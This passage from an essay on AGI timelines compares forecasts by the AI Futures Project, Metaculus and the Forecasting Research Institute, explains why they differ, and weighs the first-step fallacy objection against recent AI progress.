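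The group had based that date on time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged in August. They preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The number of doublings is

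log₂[ (20 − 1) / (2 − 1) ] ≈ 4.2

That takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028. If uplift were 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Its three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The AI Futures Project also judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its 2027 scenario.

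Three months later, the group revised its forecasts in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. By this they meant a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also arrive before 2028.

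METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. From its figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of their original scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November below 4%. The similar dates from their three methods were therefore poor evidence that the dates were right. The forecasters had chosen the inputs to all three, so the results could share the same errors.

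The November post again uses several methods. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff members' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. These results aren't independent either, since most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic.

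METR was much less certain than the new dates might suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the progress index covers easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR had little confidence in its conclusion about bottlenecks, having changed its mind about them several times during the study. It also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic kept confidential had more than one plausible interpretation.

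The report justifies taking 2027 much more seriously than before, but not treating it as the expected date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised if, without any slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Why current forecasts differ by decades

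Metaculus, a website where people make and update forecasts, has two well-known questions about AGI. In July 2026, its forecast dates fell between those of the other forecasters.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
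| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, including some robotics | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates depend on detailed rules for when a milestone counts as reached. For weakly general AI, a single system must do well on a school mathematics test and a test of ambiguous sentences, pass a form of Turing test, and learn to explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. Developers have little reason to test one system on all four. The harder question also requires the system to assemble a model car, so it would stay open even if an AI company automated its entire research department with a system that couldn't do this.

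Definitions explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's experts were forecasting when AI would be better than nine in ten professionals, which sounds easier than beating the top experts, yet their date is more than twenty years later. The institute's definition also required most of its panel to agree that AGI existed, but that would probably not add decades, even if the experts were slow to recognize it.

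Timing explains some of the difference, since the institute questioned its panel months before METR's report on Anthropic. Policy assumptions explain another part. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, while the other forecasters have to allow for that possibility. If a milestone has a 60% chance of being reached by 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 50% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 30%. Slowdowns are a realistic possibility. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

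The rest of the disagreement is about which trends will continue. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to speed up as AI takes over more of it. A forecaster who thinks hardware or judgement will hold research back can accept every measurement made in 2026 and still give a date in the 2040s.

### The first-step objection

All these extrapolations assume that current progress leads towards the milestone. Dreyfus's warning about the first-step fallacy applies to that assumption. He took the phrase from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. In 1954 a team from IBM and Georgetown University had a computer translate more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The team's leaders suggested that machine translation might be largely solved within three to five years. But adding words and rules didn't lead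 to good translation, which came decades later with programs that learned from enormous collections of translated text.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell renewed the objection in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. She argued that people wrongly treat success at narrow tasks as a step along a continuous path to general intelligence, and that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle. For example, Deep Blue played superhuman chess but was no closer to understanding a newspaper.

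Recent progress is evidence against part of this objection. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas developers now use the same general methods, and often the same model, for translation, programming and mathematics. Even Naam, who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, thinks it is becoming superhuman in the most formal parts of mathematics. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games unfamiliar to the player. Anyone who dismissed language models in 2021 as a first step in the wrong direction would have failed to predict most of this progress.

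The objection still applies to the step from work that a program can check to work that requires judgement. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains on checkable work, but continued progress there may not lead to the ability to choose a good research direction. Most of METR's long trend comes from checkable work. As of November, models had not designed a test that METR's researchers wanted to use. If they begin to do so, the objection will be much weaker than it is now.
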